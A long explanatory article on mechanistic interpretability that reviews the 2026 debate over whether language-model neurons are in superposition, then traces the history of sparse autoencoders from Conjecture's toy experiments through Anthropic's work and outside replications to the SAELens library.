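These similarities are weak evidence, because polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Shi and colleagues give the example of two neurons that each represent one feature. If the two feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere and there is no superposition. People confuse the two ideas often enough that one researcher wrote a post called *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

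One comment printed with the article reported a test, on a trained transformer, of the theory's assumption that features are directions. Earlier researchers had trained a transformer on moves in the board game Othello and could not read the state of the board from its activations with a linear probe, which counted against the assumption. Chris Olah, one of the article's authors, suggested that the model might be using different features. Neel Nanda then found that a linear probe works well if it classifies pieces as "my colour" or "opponent's colour" instead of black or white. The result supports the assumption, but a network can represent features as directions without having more features than dimensions.

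Gurnee and colleagues came closer to a direct test in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). They looked for over 100 known features in seven language models, using probes restricted to a few neurons. In early layers, individual neurons responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated phrases, and summing the activations of three such neurons identified the compound almost perfectly. In middle layers, some neurons seemed to respond to only one feature, such as French text. Shi and colleagues point out that Gurnee's team did not try to show that any layer held more features than neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that superposition in large language models is still "a hypothesis, not an established fact".

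### The challenge of 2026

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition had been the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata had helped produce the original evidence for superposition there. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons, and they thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to read out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this type.

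Cammarata also updated InceptionV1's architecture with later techniques for helping deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%. This undermines one of the four similarities in the 2022 article, since rare features alone cannot explain why the original network's later layers were so hard to interpret.

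Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks overlap features when they run out of neurons, neurons in the smallest versions should have mixed unrelated things the most. Instead, they stood for broader concepts. For example, a small network had one neuron for all cars, while a larger one had several for different kinds. This is the best evidence in the essay because the two explanations predict different results.

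For language models, Cammarata's evidence is more preliminary. In Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) had one main job. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. By contrast, in 2023 Bricken and colleagues had scored the median neuron in their small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata attributes much of the remaining mixture to neurons that take on related jobs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single job.

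*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, used less subjective measures. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few blocks of neurons, called experts, while the other experts stay off. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

The team also traced what made each neuron fire and how later neurons used its output. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model used these descriptions to judge with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, which is easier to tell apart than similar passages would be. Replacing an ablated neuron with activations simulated from its description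 reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

The third challenge came from Anthropic's own fellowship programme. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the model's output, whereas most earlier researchers had looked at what makes neurons fire. Each neuron has one fixed output vector. If that vector mixed two unrelated features, the neuron would tend to add both whenever it fired, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted one.

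Shone and Dunlap read the vectors with a tool called the J-lens. Elie explains in *J-space, open models* that it works by nudging the residual stream at one layer, recording how the final layer moves, and averaging this over many texts. The result shows which tokens a direction makes more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for two inputs with little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases.

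This suggests that earlier researchers sometimes called neurons polysemantic because they looked only at the inputs. But the J-lens describes directions in terms of tokens, so it may miss concepts that don't clearly affect word choice.

Researchers who trace computations through a model have also begun to analyze neurons again. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features.

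### The replies

The most general argument for superposition is that a network with many more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron, so some neurons must respond to several features (*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, 2026). This reasoning is valid, but it depends on how many features the network has, and Cammarata's small networks had fewer, broader features.

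A network can also store many facts without a separate feature for each. Elhage and colleagues describe four neurons for shapes and four for colours, which can represent any of 16 coloured shapes with no overlap. Shone and Dunlap found something similar for facts in language models. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

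Other researchers still find many polysemantic neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* examined several language models and found that even the neurons most closely associated with a concept consistently responded to other concepts too. How strongly a neuron fired often indicated which concept was present. This partly fits the Goodfire results, since Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when they fire unusually strongly. The two sides disagree partly because they differ in how much they count weak activations.

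The most detailed reply, a transfer test in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the Granite family, the number rose only 1.4-fold.

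For the model Goodfire had studied, inneratom-ai found that the share of neurons kept rises from 7.8% to about 18% when the count includes the shared expert, a block of always-active neurons that Goodfire had left untouched. The sparsity finding still holds, but the numbers are less impressive in other models. Having more active neurons doesn't make any one of them harder to interpret, but it does make a full explanation of a prediction longer.

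Mixture-of-experts models may also be an easy case. *Toy Models of Superposition* predicted in 2022 that they would have less superposition, because they can have more neurons when most stay off. Finding clean neurons in such a model is consistent with the theory that Goodfire rejects. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Cammarata reports roughly similar results for dense models, which have no router, but Tigges and colleagues published their detailed measurements for only one model.

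The choice of text also matters. testingthewaters (2026) asks in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* whether the descriptions would still work on gibberish, on patterns the model has to learn from its prompt, or on prompts written to bypass its safety training. Safety researchers care most about such unusual inputs, and a neuron that seems to have one function in ordinary text could have a different one in these cases.

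Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. This would reconcile much of the evidence. A single MLP layer often has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. If more than a quarter of those neurons each add something with a distinct meaning, the stream must carry more meaningful directions than it has dimensions, so some must overlap. Readable neurons would then be evidence for superposition in the stream, if later layers can still distinguish the directions.

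### What would decide it

Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition is testable in principle. It requires that the features' directions overlap and that a single decoder can recover every feature to a stated accuracy. A layer with 1,000 neurons from which one decoder could recover 3,000 distinct features would meet the definition and refute the view that its neurons are its only features. Researchers could not take the number of features from the size of an SAE's dictionary, because they choose that size themselves. To show that the model uses the features, they would also have to change individual features and see the predicted effect on the model's behaviour.

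A second circuit like the supposed car-and-dog one would also support superposition, if researchers could show that later neurons read the combination. On the other side, the most useful experiment would repeat Cammarata's size comparison with language models. Researchers would train dense models of different sizes on the same text, then ask people to judge whether each model's neurons mix unrelated things, without telling them its size. More mixing in the smaller models would favour superposition, while broader concepts in them would favour Cammarata. The raters should also see random directions alongside the neurons as a control, since people can often find a theme in any set of texts. In late November inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to test Cammarata's figure of 90%.

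## Sparse autoencoders: a replication that became the published paper

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became a central tool for separating overlapping features. Anthropic published its detailed demonstration of SAEs in October 2023, but a small group of outsiders had published a similar result a few weeks earlier. Their work began as a replication of a report from another company. SAEs find readable features in small language models, but it is much less clear whether those features are the basic units of the models' computation.

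### From toy data to open models

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI company Conjecture posted an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. The features were 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, and each data point was the sum of about five of them at random strengths. They trained the SAE only on these sums. To score it, they matched each true direction with the closest one in the SAE's dictionary and computed their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

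With a suitable sparsity penalty, the SAE recovered the true features almost completely, even when its dictionary was several times larger than necessary. This slightly surprised the team, because training optimizes only for sparsity and reconstruction, and other directions might have done just as well on both. When the penalty was too low, the SAE reconstructed the data well but found the wrong features, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that the features are right.

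The team then tried the method on its own six-layer language model. Nobody knew that model's true features, so the researchers looked for signs that had accompanied success on the artificial data. One sign was that dictionaries of different sizes shared many features, which would be unlikely if the features were wrong. On the language model the dictionaries often differed, and Conjecture could not tell whether the method had worked. Sharkey later called these results underwhelming and suspected that the SAEs had not been trained for long enough. He also regretted publishing a very tentative estimate of over 100,000 features in 256 dimensions, because many readers had taken it too seriously.

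Conjecture kept its code private, so Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs wrote their own, with Sharkey answering questions. In early June 2023 they posted a replication of the toy experiments and their code. Two weeks later they reported replicating Conjecture's follow-up work on tiny transformers. Sharkey remembers that Riggs also found a mistake in the original method. Conjecture had divided the sparsity penalty by the number of features in the dictionary, which weakened the penalty for large dictionaries and made good settings harder to find.

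In September the replicators published their own paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), which applied the method to EleutherAI's open Pythia models. The peer-reviewed version (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Sharkey supervised the project and co-authored the paper, so only the June replications count as reproductions by outsiders.

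### What the SAEs found in Pythia

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. One training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. To score the features, they used OpenAI's automated method, which Anthropic also used with Claude. Cunningham's team had GPT-4 describe each feature and GPT-3.5 predict its activity from the description. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

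On average, SAE features scored higher than random directions, the stream's own dimensions, and directions from two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. Many individual scores were modest. The first five features in one dictionary, which were not selected for quality, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

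The team also tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour. A model should complete "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with "Bob". The researchers ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" instead of "Bob" and recorded how active each feature was. They then copied those values into the run on the original sentence, a few features at a time, until the model's predictions resembled those for the Vanessa version. They needed fewer changes with SAE features than with PCA directions.

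However, the SAEs lost a lot of information. Replacing one layer's residual stream in Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The method also worked less well on MLP layers, where many features never became active.

### Anthropic's one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied MLP layers in *Towards Monosemanticity*, published on 4 October 2023. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, which they described as perhaps the simplest language model they profoundly did not understand. In a one-layer model, each feature affects the output almost linearly, so researchers can read from the weights which tokens that feature makes more likely.

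The team focused on one dictionary of 4,096 features. It excluded 168 that were never active in a large sample of text and 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, then rated a sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. The examples covered the whole range of activation strengths, because a neuron that responds to several things can seem to respond to only one when judged by its strongest activations. The median rating was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons.

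This is a very large difference, but it comes from one rater on the team and only 162 features and neurons. The difference was smaller in an automated test, in which Claude received a description of a feature or neuron and judged whether it would make a given token more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

To measure how much of the layer the features captured, the team replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. This raised the model's loss by 21% of the increase caused by setting the whole layer to zero, so the SAE recovered 79% of the loss. A dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues advised caution about these figures because the last few per cent may depend on a very large number of rare features.

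### The Arabic feature

The article's best evidence concerns a few features the team examined in detail. One responds to Arabic script, which Persian and Urdu also use. The team chose it partly because a computer can easily check which characters are Arabic.

Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share was 25% at its weakest activations and 98% at its strongest. The feature also missed some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-" ("the") in several examples, where another Arabic feature was active.

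The feature also affected the model's output as expected. Switching it off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When the team gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value, the model switched to Arabic script instead of continuing to count. The SAE could not have learned this effect directly, because it was trained on the layer's activations, not the model's output.

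No single neuron matched the Arabic feature. The team searched for neurons with Arabic script among their 20 strongest examples and found only one, with a single Arabic example. The neuron whose activity was most similar to the feature's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Anyone examining the model one neuron at a time would probably have missed the feature.

Such examples show what an SAE can find, but they are not typical. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged picking these features because they were easy to analyze. They used the ratings to judge the rest.

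### How the two methods compare

Three days after Anthropic's article came out, a member of the outside team compared the two methods in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023). Both teams used the same basic SAE design, but they differed in most other respects:

| | Outside team | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers) | Custom model with 1 layer |
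| Parameters, excluding vocabulary matrices | 19 million and 300 million | About 200,000 |
| Activations studied | Mainly the residual stream | MLP neurons |
| Directions for detecting and reconstructing a feature | The same | Learned separately |
| SAE training data | 5 to 50 million vectors | 8 billion vectors |
| Features that stopped activating | Left alone | Reset during training |
| Models used for automated scoring | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Claude |
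| Tests of cause and effect | Switching features off, copying them between sentences, tracing them across layers | Switching features off, holding them at a high value |

Using the same direction to detect and to reconstruct a feature has a drawback when two features have similar directions. The best direction for detecting the first is then tilted away from the second, so it differs from the best direction for reconstructing the first. Bricken and colleagues found such tilting in their SAEs. Cunningham and colleagues used one direction for both because it halved the memory needed and made each feature easier to define. They saw no loss of performance on the residual stream, but some on MLP layers.

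The two sets of results support each other well because the set-ups were so different. Anthropic studied a one-layer model, which is a poor guide to deeper ones, so Bricken and colleagues cited the outside researchers' work as evidence that their own findings would carry over. The outside researchers had struggled to produce a good dictionary for an MLP layer, and Anthropic did so by training for longer and resetting inactive features.

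*Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* calls this "a form of replication". Sharkey objected to calling either his interim report or the Pythia paper a reproduction of Anthropic's results, since both came first. The teams had also been in contact. Trenton Bricken had commented on Conjecture's report in 2022, and in its article Anthropic thanked four of the Pythia paper's five authors for feedback. Anthropic also credited Sharkey's team with focusing on SAEs while Anthropic was still exploring several approaches.

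### Nanda's re-implementation

Neel Nanda wrote the only outside comment printed with Anthropic's article. He had worked at Anthropic and co-authored some of its early interpretability articles, so he was a well-informed outsider. He described his replication in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023).

Nanda used a public one-layer model with 2,048 neurons, trained on web text and Python code. He trained an SAE with 16,384 features on 2 billion tokens, which took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. His first few attempts failed because the sparsity penalty was too high and almost all the features stopped activating.

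The finished SAE recovered 92% of the loss by Anthropic's measure. That measure is somewhat generous because its baseline sets the whole layer to zero, which is unusually damaging. Nanda found that replacing every activation with its average recovered 25%. Against that baseline, his SAE recovered about 89%, which is still high.

Excluding very rare features, Nanda judged six of the first eight he looked at to be interpretable. One responded to headlines and title case. Another responded to phrases such as "and I" and made "'ll" more likely as the next token. Eight features are far too few to reliably estimate what percentage are interpretable, and Nanda said he had not studied the question rigorously. He had also made a programming mistake that let the lengths of the feature directions vary, which he thought might have affected some results.

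Nanda also checked how many neurons each feature involved. About 4% of the features consisted mostly of a single neuron and another 4% of two to ten, while the other 92% were spread over many. He was surprised, having expected many features to involve only a few neurons. The result supports Anthropic's finding that most SAE features are not just individual neurons, although Nanda noted that an SAE might add noise to a feature that actually involves fewer neurons.

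Nanda concluded that the core results seemed to replicate. He released two trained SAEs, a tutorial and his training code, so other people could examine features without training anything themselves.

### Thousands of rare features with one direction

About 60% of the features in Nanda's replication were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and he could not interpret them. They contributed almost nothing, since removing them reduced the recovered loss only from 92% to 91%. Anthropic's dictionary had a similar group, but it made up only 7% of the features. Nanda's simpler method of resetting inactive features may explain the difference.

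Nearly all of the rare features detected the same thing. An SAE feature has one direction that determines when it activates and another that it adds to the reconstruction. For 97.5% of the rare features, the detecting direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average, and on one input 95% of them were active at once. Their reconstructing directions had little in common.

Nanda then trained a second SAE from a different random starting point. It developed the same kind of group, and the average detecting directions of the two groups had a cosine similarity of 0.96. He took this as a sign that the direction reflected something real about the language model and wasn't just an accident of training. Bricken and colleagues, by contrast, thought their own rare features were an artefact of training the SAE. When Nanda prevented the features from using the shared direction, a new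 group formed around a different direction.

A reader of Nanda's post suggested that these features were becoming permanently inactive. Training pushes useless features to activate as rarely as possible. There may be one direction that best achieves this, and all the useless features would move towards it. Nanda found this explanation persuasive.

Anthropic proposed a more specific mechanism in its *Circuits Updates* of February 2024. Some of the transformer's neurons are only weakly active on any text. The SAE subtracts a constant from each neuron's activation before looking for features, so these neurons always give it roughly the same non-zero input. If that input is −0.2, for example, a weight of 5 on it lowers a feature's activity by 1 on every token. Weights on these neurons can therefore switch off useless features, and since the neurons are the same in every run, those features end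 up with the same direction.

This explanation also fits the bias terms of Nanda's rare features. The reader had expected these to be unusually negative, which would also keep the features inactive, but they were not. If the weights on the quiet neurons already kept the features inactive, the features would not have needed unusually negative biases.

If Anthropic is right, both sides were partly correct. The direction depends on the language model, but it doesn't represent a concept, and the group is a by-product of SAE training. Finding the same direction from different random starts is therefore not enough to show that it is a meaningful feature.

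### When a feature makes no sense

Tom Angsten later began another replication, expecting the features to be highly interpretable. At first, he blamed any feature he couldn't understand on poor settings, a bug in his code or a weakness of the method. He came to believe that some features might be hard to interpret even if the sparse autoencoder had found exactly the ones the model uses.

His argument depends on the one-layer design. Each feature there adds a fixed amount to every token's score, multiplied by the feature's strength a. When one feature dominates the prediction, the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is

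P(token 2) / P(token 1) = exp(a · (l₂ − l₁))

where l₁ and l₂ are the amounts the feature adds to the two scores at strength 1. As a increases, this ratio can only keep rising or keep falling. Now suppose the model needs to represent the temperature in weather reports. The word "pleasant" becomes more likely relative to "unpleasant" as a cold day gets warmer, then less likely again as it gets very hot. A single feature cannot produce this pattern. The model would need at least two features together, and either one might look meaningless on its own.

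Angsten considered this weak evidence and did not know how often it happens with real text. It is a reasonable argument against treating every unreadable feature as a failure of the SAE. But it makes the method harder to test, because someone who expects some correct features to be unreadable can explain away the unreadable features in almost any dictionary.

### Are they the model's own features?

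The claim that SAEs find many interpretable features in small language models is confirmed. Two teams found them with separate code in different models, and Nanda found them in a third model. The features were easier to interpret than neurons in the tests the teams ran, though later research has found neurons in large models easier to interpret than Anthropic's early ratings suggested. An SAE can still waste much of its dictionary and lose a noticeable part of what the model computes.

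The evidence so far does not support the stronger claim that these features are the model's own units. Bricken and colleagues never fully made that claim. They took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description, though they were encouraged that similar features appeared in a second transformer. In a later informal note, Anthropic reported that it was still finding interpretable features but had no clear evidence that they were the "true features".

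The best argument for the claim is that features such as the Arabic one have sensible effects on the output, even though SAE training doesn't use the output. This shows that the direction affects the model's computation. But a fragment of one of the model's own units, or a blend of two that usually occur together, could also have sensible effects.

Dictionary size is one reason for doubt. Anthropic's dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that decode to ordinary text. A larger dictionary had even more. Bricken and colleagues suggested that all these dictionaries describe the same structure at different levels of detail. If they are right, as they may well be, the researcher's choice of dictionary size partly determines what counts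 as one feature. Sharkey suspects that SAE features are too fine-grained, and that SAEs find directions that are easy to separate rather than those that matter most to how the network works.

The sparsity setting matters too. Cunningham and colleagues found that reconstruction got worse smoothly as they increased the penalty, with no obvious point marking the right number of active features. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide up a model's activity. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that there is a correct number, and that an SAE with too few active features mixes together features that tend to occur at the same time. This agrees with Conjecture's toy experiments, in which only a certain range of penalties recovered the true features, but nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check the setting against.

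## SAELens: from one researcher's GPT-2 release to a shared tool

Nanda's replication gave outsiders two trained SAEs, but only for a one-layer model. In February 2024 Joseph Bloom, a former computational biologist who was in a training programme for AI safety researchers, released 12 SAEs for GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model. The code he wrote for them grew into SAELens, a library that other researchers now use to train, load and analyze SAEs.

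### Twelve dictionaries for GPT-2 Small

As Bloom (2024) explains in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, each SAE reads the residual stream at the input to one layer. The stream has 768 dimensions and each SAE has 24,576 features, or 32 per dimension. Bloom trained each SAE in about three hours on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, split into pieces of 128 tokens. A week earlier, an SAE with about 50,000 features had taken him 20 hours and a billion tokens to train.

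Bloom credited the improvement to three pieces of advice. Anthropic had recommended starting the constant b_d at the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Arthur Conmy, who mentored Bloom alongside Nanda, had found that raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training kept more features active. The third was to use ghost gradients, a new Anthropic technique meant to revive features that never activate.

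The results for half of the layers were:

| Layer | Variance explained | Active features per token | Features that ever activate | Model's loss with the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.2% | 12 | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 3 | 97.0% | 26 | 86.3% | 3.48 |
| 6 | 93.9% | 50 | 100% | 3.44 |
| 9 | 92.1% | 71 | 100% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 91.1% | 54 | 100% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 93.3% | 59 | 100% | 3.57 |

For the last column, Bloom replaced the residual stream at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the remaining layers as usual. GPT-2 Small's normal loss is about 3.3. In his training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, Bloom warns that the percentage of loss recovered makes SAEs look better than they are, even more so for the residual stream than for MLP layers, so the raw loss is more informative here.

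A loss of 3.57 means that the model typically gives the correct token about a quarter less probability than before. One reader pointed out that a rise of 0.3 is roughly the difference in loss between the Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters, although the comparison is loose because those models use different text and tokens. Bloom agreed that the scores were "pretty good" only relative to his earlier ones. The same reader doubted that the model actually computes with the features in such a dictionary. Another reader replied that people can explain a narrow task or monitor a model without a near-perfect reconstruction.

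Bloom had less evidence that the features were interpretable. He showed a few examples, including a feature that made presidents' first names more likely and one that responded to thanks and apologies, but he had not yet analyzed the dictionaries extensively.

### The ghost-gradients bug

An SAE feature is dead if its input z is negative on every text. ReLU turns all these inputs into zero, so a small change to the feature's weights changes nothing and training gets no signal about how to improve it. Anthropic proposed a way round this in January 2024:

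1. Run the SAE normally and record the error, which is the part of the activation vector that it failed to reconstruct.
2. Run it again with only the dead features, using exp(z) instead of ReLU(z).
3. Scale the result to half the length of the error, and measure how far it is from the error.
4. Scale this distance to the size of the normal reconstruction loss and add it to the total loss.

The exponential is always positive and increases with z, so training can raise a dead feature's input. It tends to do so when the feature would help explain the error.

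Bloom's code computed exp(ReLU(z)) instead of the correct exp(z). At z = −2, exp(z) is 0.135, and it rises slightly if z does. In Bloom's version, ReLU turns every negative z into 0, so the result is exactly 1 for all of them. Training could still change the direction that a dead feature would add to the reconstruction, but it had no gradient for the weights that determine when the feature activates.

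Bloom had published his training code, and a reader reported the error within a day. He put a notice at the top of his post and ran ablations, training runs that changed parts of the procedure, which showed that ghost gradients had not worked as intended. The later layers had few dead features mainly because Bloom had also made the dictionaries smaller, and this had hidden the bug. With the correct formula, even fewer features died.

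The dictionaries were still usable because dead features waste space but don't affect the reconstruction. At layer 0, about 4,900 of the 24,576 features were dead, but the rest explained 99% of the variance. The bug undermined Bloom's explanation of why training had become more efficient more than the dictionaries themselves.

Anthropic's ghost-gradients code also had a bug, which treated every feature as dead at the start of training. In February, Anthropic reported that the bug had improved the training loss and that ghost gradients made little difference on larger models. By April it had stopped using the method because other changes had reduced dead features to under 1%. Outsiders who followed the lab's informal notes got useful advice early, but some of it was out of date within three months.

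### A limit at 128 tokens

Samuel Marks, who had recently released SAEs of his own, checked two of Bloom's with separately written evaluation code. His sparsity figures roughly agreed with Bloom's, but his loss figures did not. At layer 1, he got a loss of 6.45 on OpenWebText, where Bloom had reported 3.33. Marks thought a bug was as likely to be in his own code as in Bloom's.

Logan Riggs, one of the researchers behind the Pythia SAEs, traced the failure to text length. Bloom had trained and tested on texts of 128 tokens, while Marks had used longer ones. When Marks kept to 128 tokens, he reproduced Bloom's results. The SAEs probably failed on longer texts because GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector for each position, and they had not been trained on the vectors for positions beyond 128. Marks's own dictionary for Pythia, a model that encodes position differently, did not have this problem.

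Marks also noticed that Bloom's code did not subtract the mean when calculating variance. Bloom accepted this and got very similar figures after correcting it. His results hold for texts of up to 128 tokens, but anyone who applied the dictionaries to longer texts would have got much worse reconstructions without any warning.

### What the library does

Bloom did not originally plan to share his code. In the introduction to an early version, *MATS SAE Training*, he wrote that others had found it useful and that he would slowly turn it into a more serious project. David Chanin of University College London became the project's other maintainer.

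Decode Research's *SAELens* documentation describes how to train SAEs, load SAEs trained by others, and analyze a model with them. The common format matters most for loading, where one command downloads an SAE and its settings, whether it is one of Bloom's or comes from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's much larger collection. Users can also write converters for SAEs from other libraries.

To use an SAE, researchers also need access to the language model's activations. SAELens works most closely with TransformerLens, a library that loads open-weight models in a standard form and names the points inside them. For example, `blocks.9.hook_resid_pre` is the residual stream at the input to layer 9. Researchers can read or change the activations at each point, much as Anthropic's staff could with their internal tool Garcon.

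Soon after Bloom's release, the developer of Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, uploaded about the first 3,000 features from each layer, and the rest followed. On *0-RES-JB*, Neuronpedia's page for layer 0, users can search for features by token or explanation, or enter text to see which features it activates. Visitors could also submit an explanation and have GPT-4 score it. One explanation of a *Star Wars* feature scored 96. The page also lists the training length of 128 tokens, so users can now see the limit that Marks ran into.

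### One analysis, step by step

Anthropic published a good example of an SAE analysis in March 2024, using an 18-layer model and the text "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". With SAELens, anyone can follow the same steps on an open model such as GPT-2 Small:

1. **Load the dictionary.** The command `SAE.from_pretrained()` takes the name of a release and a position in the model, here the input to layer 9.
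2. **Encode the sentence.** TransformerLens runs the model and records the 768 numbers in the residual stream at "Jordan". The function `sae.encode()` turns them into 24,576 feature activations. On average, about 71 of these are above zero at this layer.
3. **Find the features that matter.** The most active feature may have nothing to do with sport, so Anthropic estimated each feature's effect on the answer.
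4. **Look them up.** Neuronpedia shows other texts that activate each of the leading features. In Anthropic's example, the top feature responded to words such as "layup" and "point guard".
5. **Ablate one.** This checks whether the estimate from step 3 was right.

For step 3, Anthropic used the formula

effect of feature i ≈ aᵢ (dᵢ · g)

where aᵢ is the feature's activation and dᵢ is its direction. The vector g describes how the model's score for "basketball" minus its score for "golf" responds to small changes in the stream at "Jordan". Subtracting the score for "golf" removes features that merely favour sports in general.

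If the basketball feature has an activation of 6, and each unit along its direction raises the difference between the two scores by 0.5, its estimated effect is 3. To test this, the researcher replaces the stream x with x − 6dᵢ. If the difference falls by about 3, the feature does help to produce "basketball". If it hardly changes, either the estimate was wrong or later parts of the model compensated for the loss. Subtracting from the original stream, instead of passing on the SAE's reconstruction, keeps the SAE's errors out of the result.

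### Two alternatives

Marks and Aaron Mueller had released their own training code and SAEs for the MLP layers of Pythia-70M in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*. They later corrected the reconstruction errors they first reported, which were too high. The library, *dictionary_learning* (Marks, Karvonen and Mueller), does much the same things as SAELens, but it reads and changes activations through nnsight.

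nnsight is not an SAE library. It competes with TransformerLens. TransformerLens rewrites each model in a common form, which makes code easy to transfer between the models it supports. nnsight works on a model's original code, so it can handle models that nobody has rewritten, but the names of the parts differ from model to model. Users no longer have to choose a whole set of tools together, because SAELens dictionaries now work with either.

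### SAELens in 2026

By late 2025, 58 people had contributed to *SAELens* (Bloom, Tigges and colleagues, 2024). Version 6, a major reorganisation, came out in July 2025. The library supports many SAE designs, and Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders* advises users on which to choose:

| Design | How it limits active features | Decode Research's label |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Penalises the total activation | Legacy |
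| Gated | Uses a similar penalty, designed to shrink activations less | Legacy |
| TopK | Keeps a fixed number of features for each token | Legacy |
| BatchTopK | Fixes only the average number across a batch of tokens | State of the art |
| JumpReLU | Switches a feature off below a learned threshold | State of the art |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | Works like BatchTopK, but smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one must also reconstruct the input | State of the art |
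| Matching Pursuit | Picks features one at a time, subtracting each before choosing the next | Research |

Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries and those in *Towards Monosemanticity* use the standard design, which Decode Research still recommends for learning how SAEs work.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so it is hard to say which design is best. *SAEBench* (2025) scores SAEs for language models on eight indirect measures. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) objected that these scores vary too much between runs to show small improvements, and they added to SAELens a test in which the true features are known.

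The test is a much larger version of Conjecture's toy experiment. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. Unlike Conjecture's features, many depend on each other. Some can be active only when a more general feature is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". The SAEs have only 4,096 features, because SAEs for real language models probably also have fewer features than the model.

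Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each SAE feature to the closest true one and checked whether the two were active at the same times. They scored the match with F1, which is 1 only if a feature never activates wrongly and never misses a case. The best SAE design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88, while linear probes, which learn from the correct answers, averaged 0.974. The data contain exactly the kind of features that SAEs are supposed to find, so a mistaken theory of features cannot explain the shortfall. Some of it may come from the small dictionaries, which encourage an SAE to mix several true features into one.

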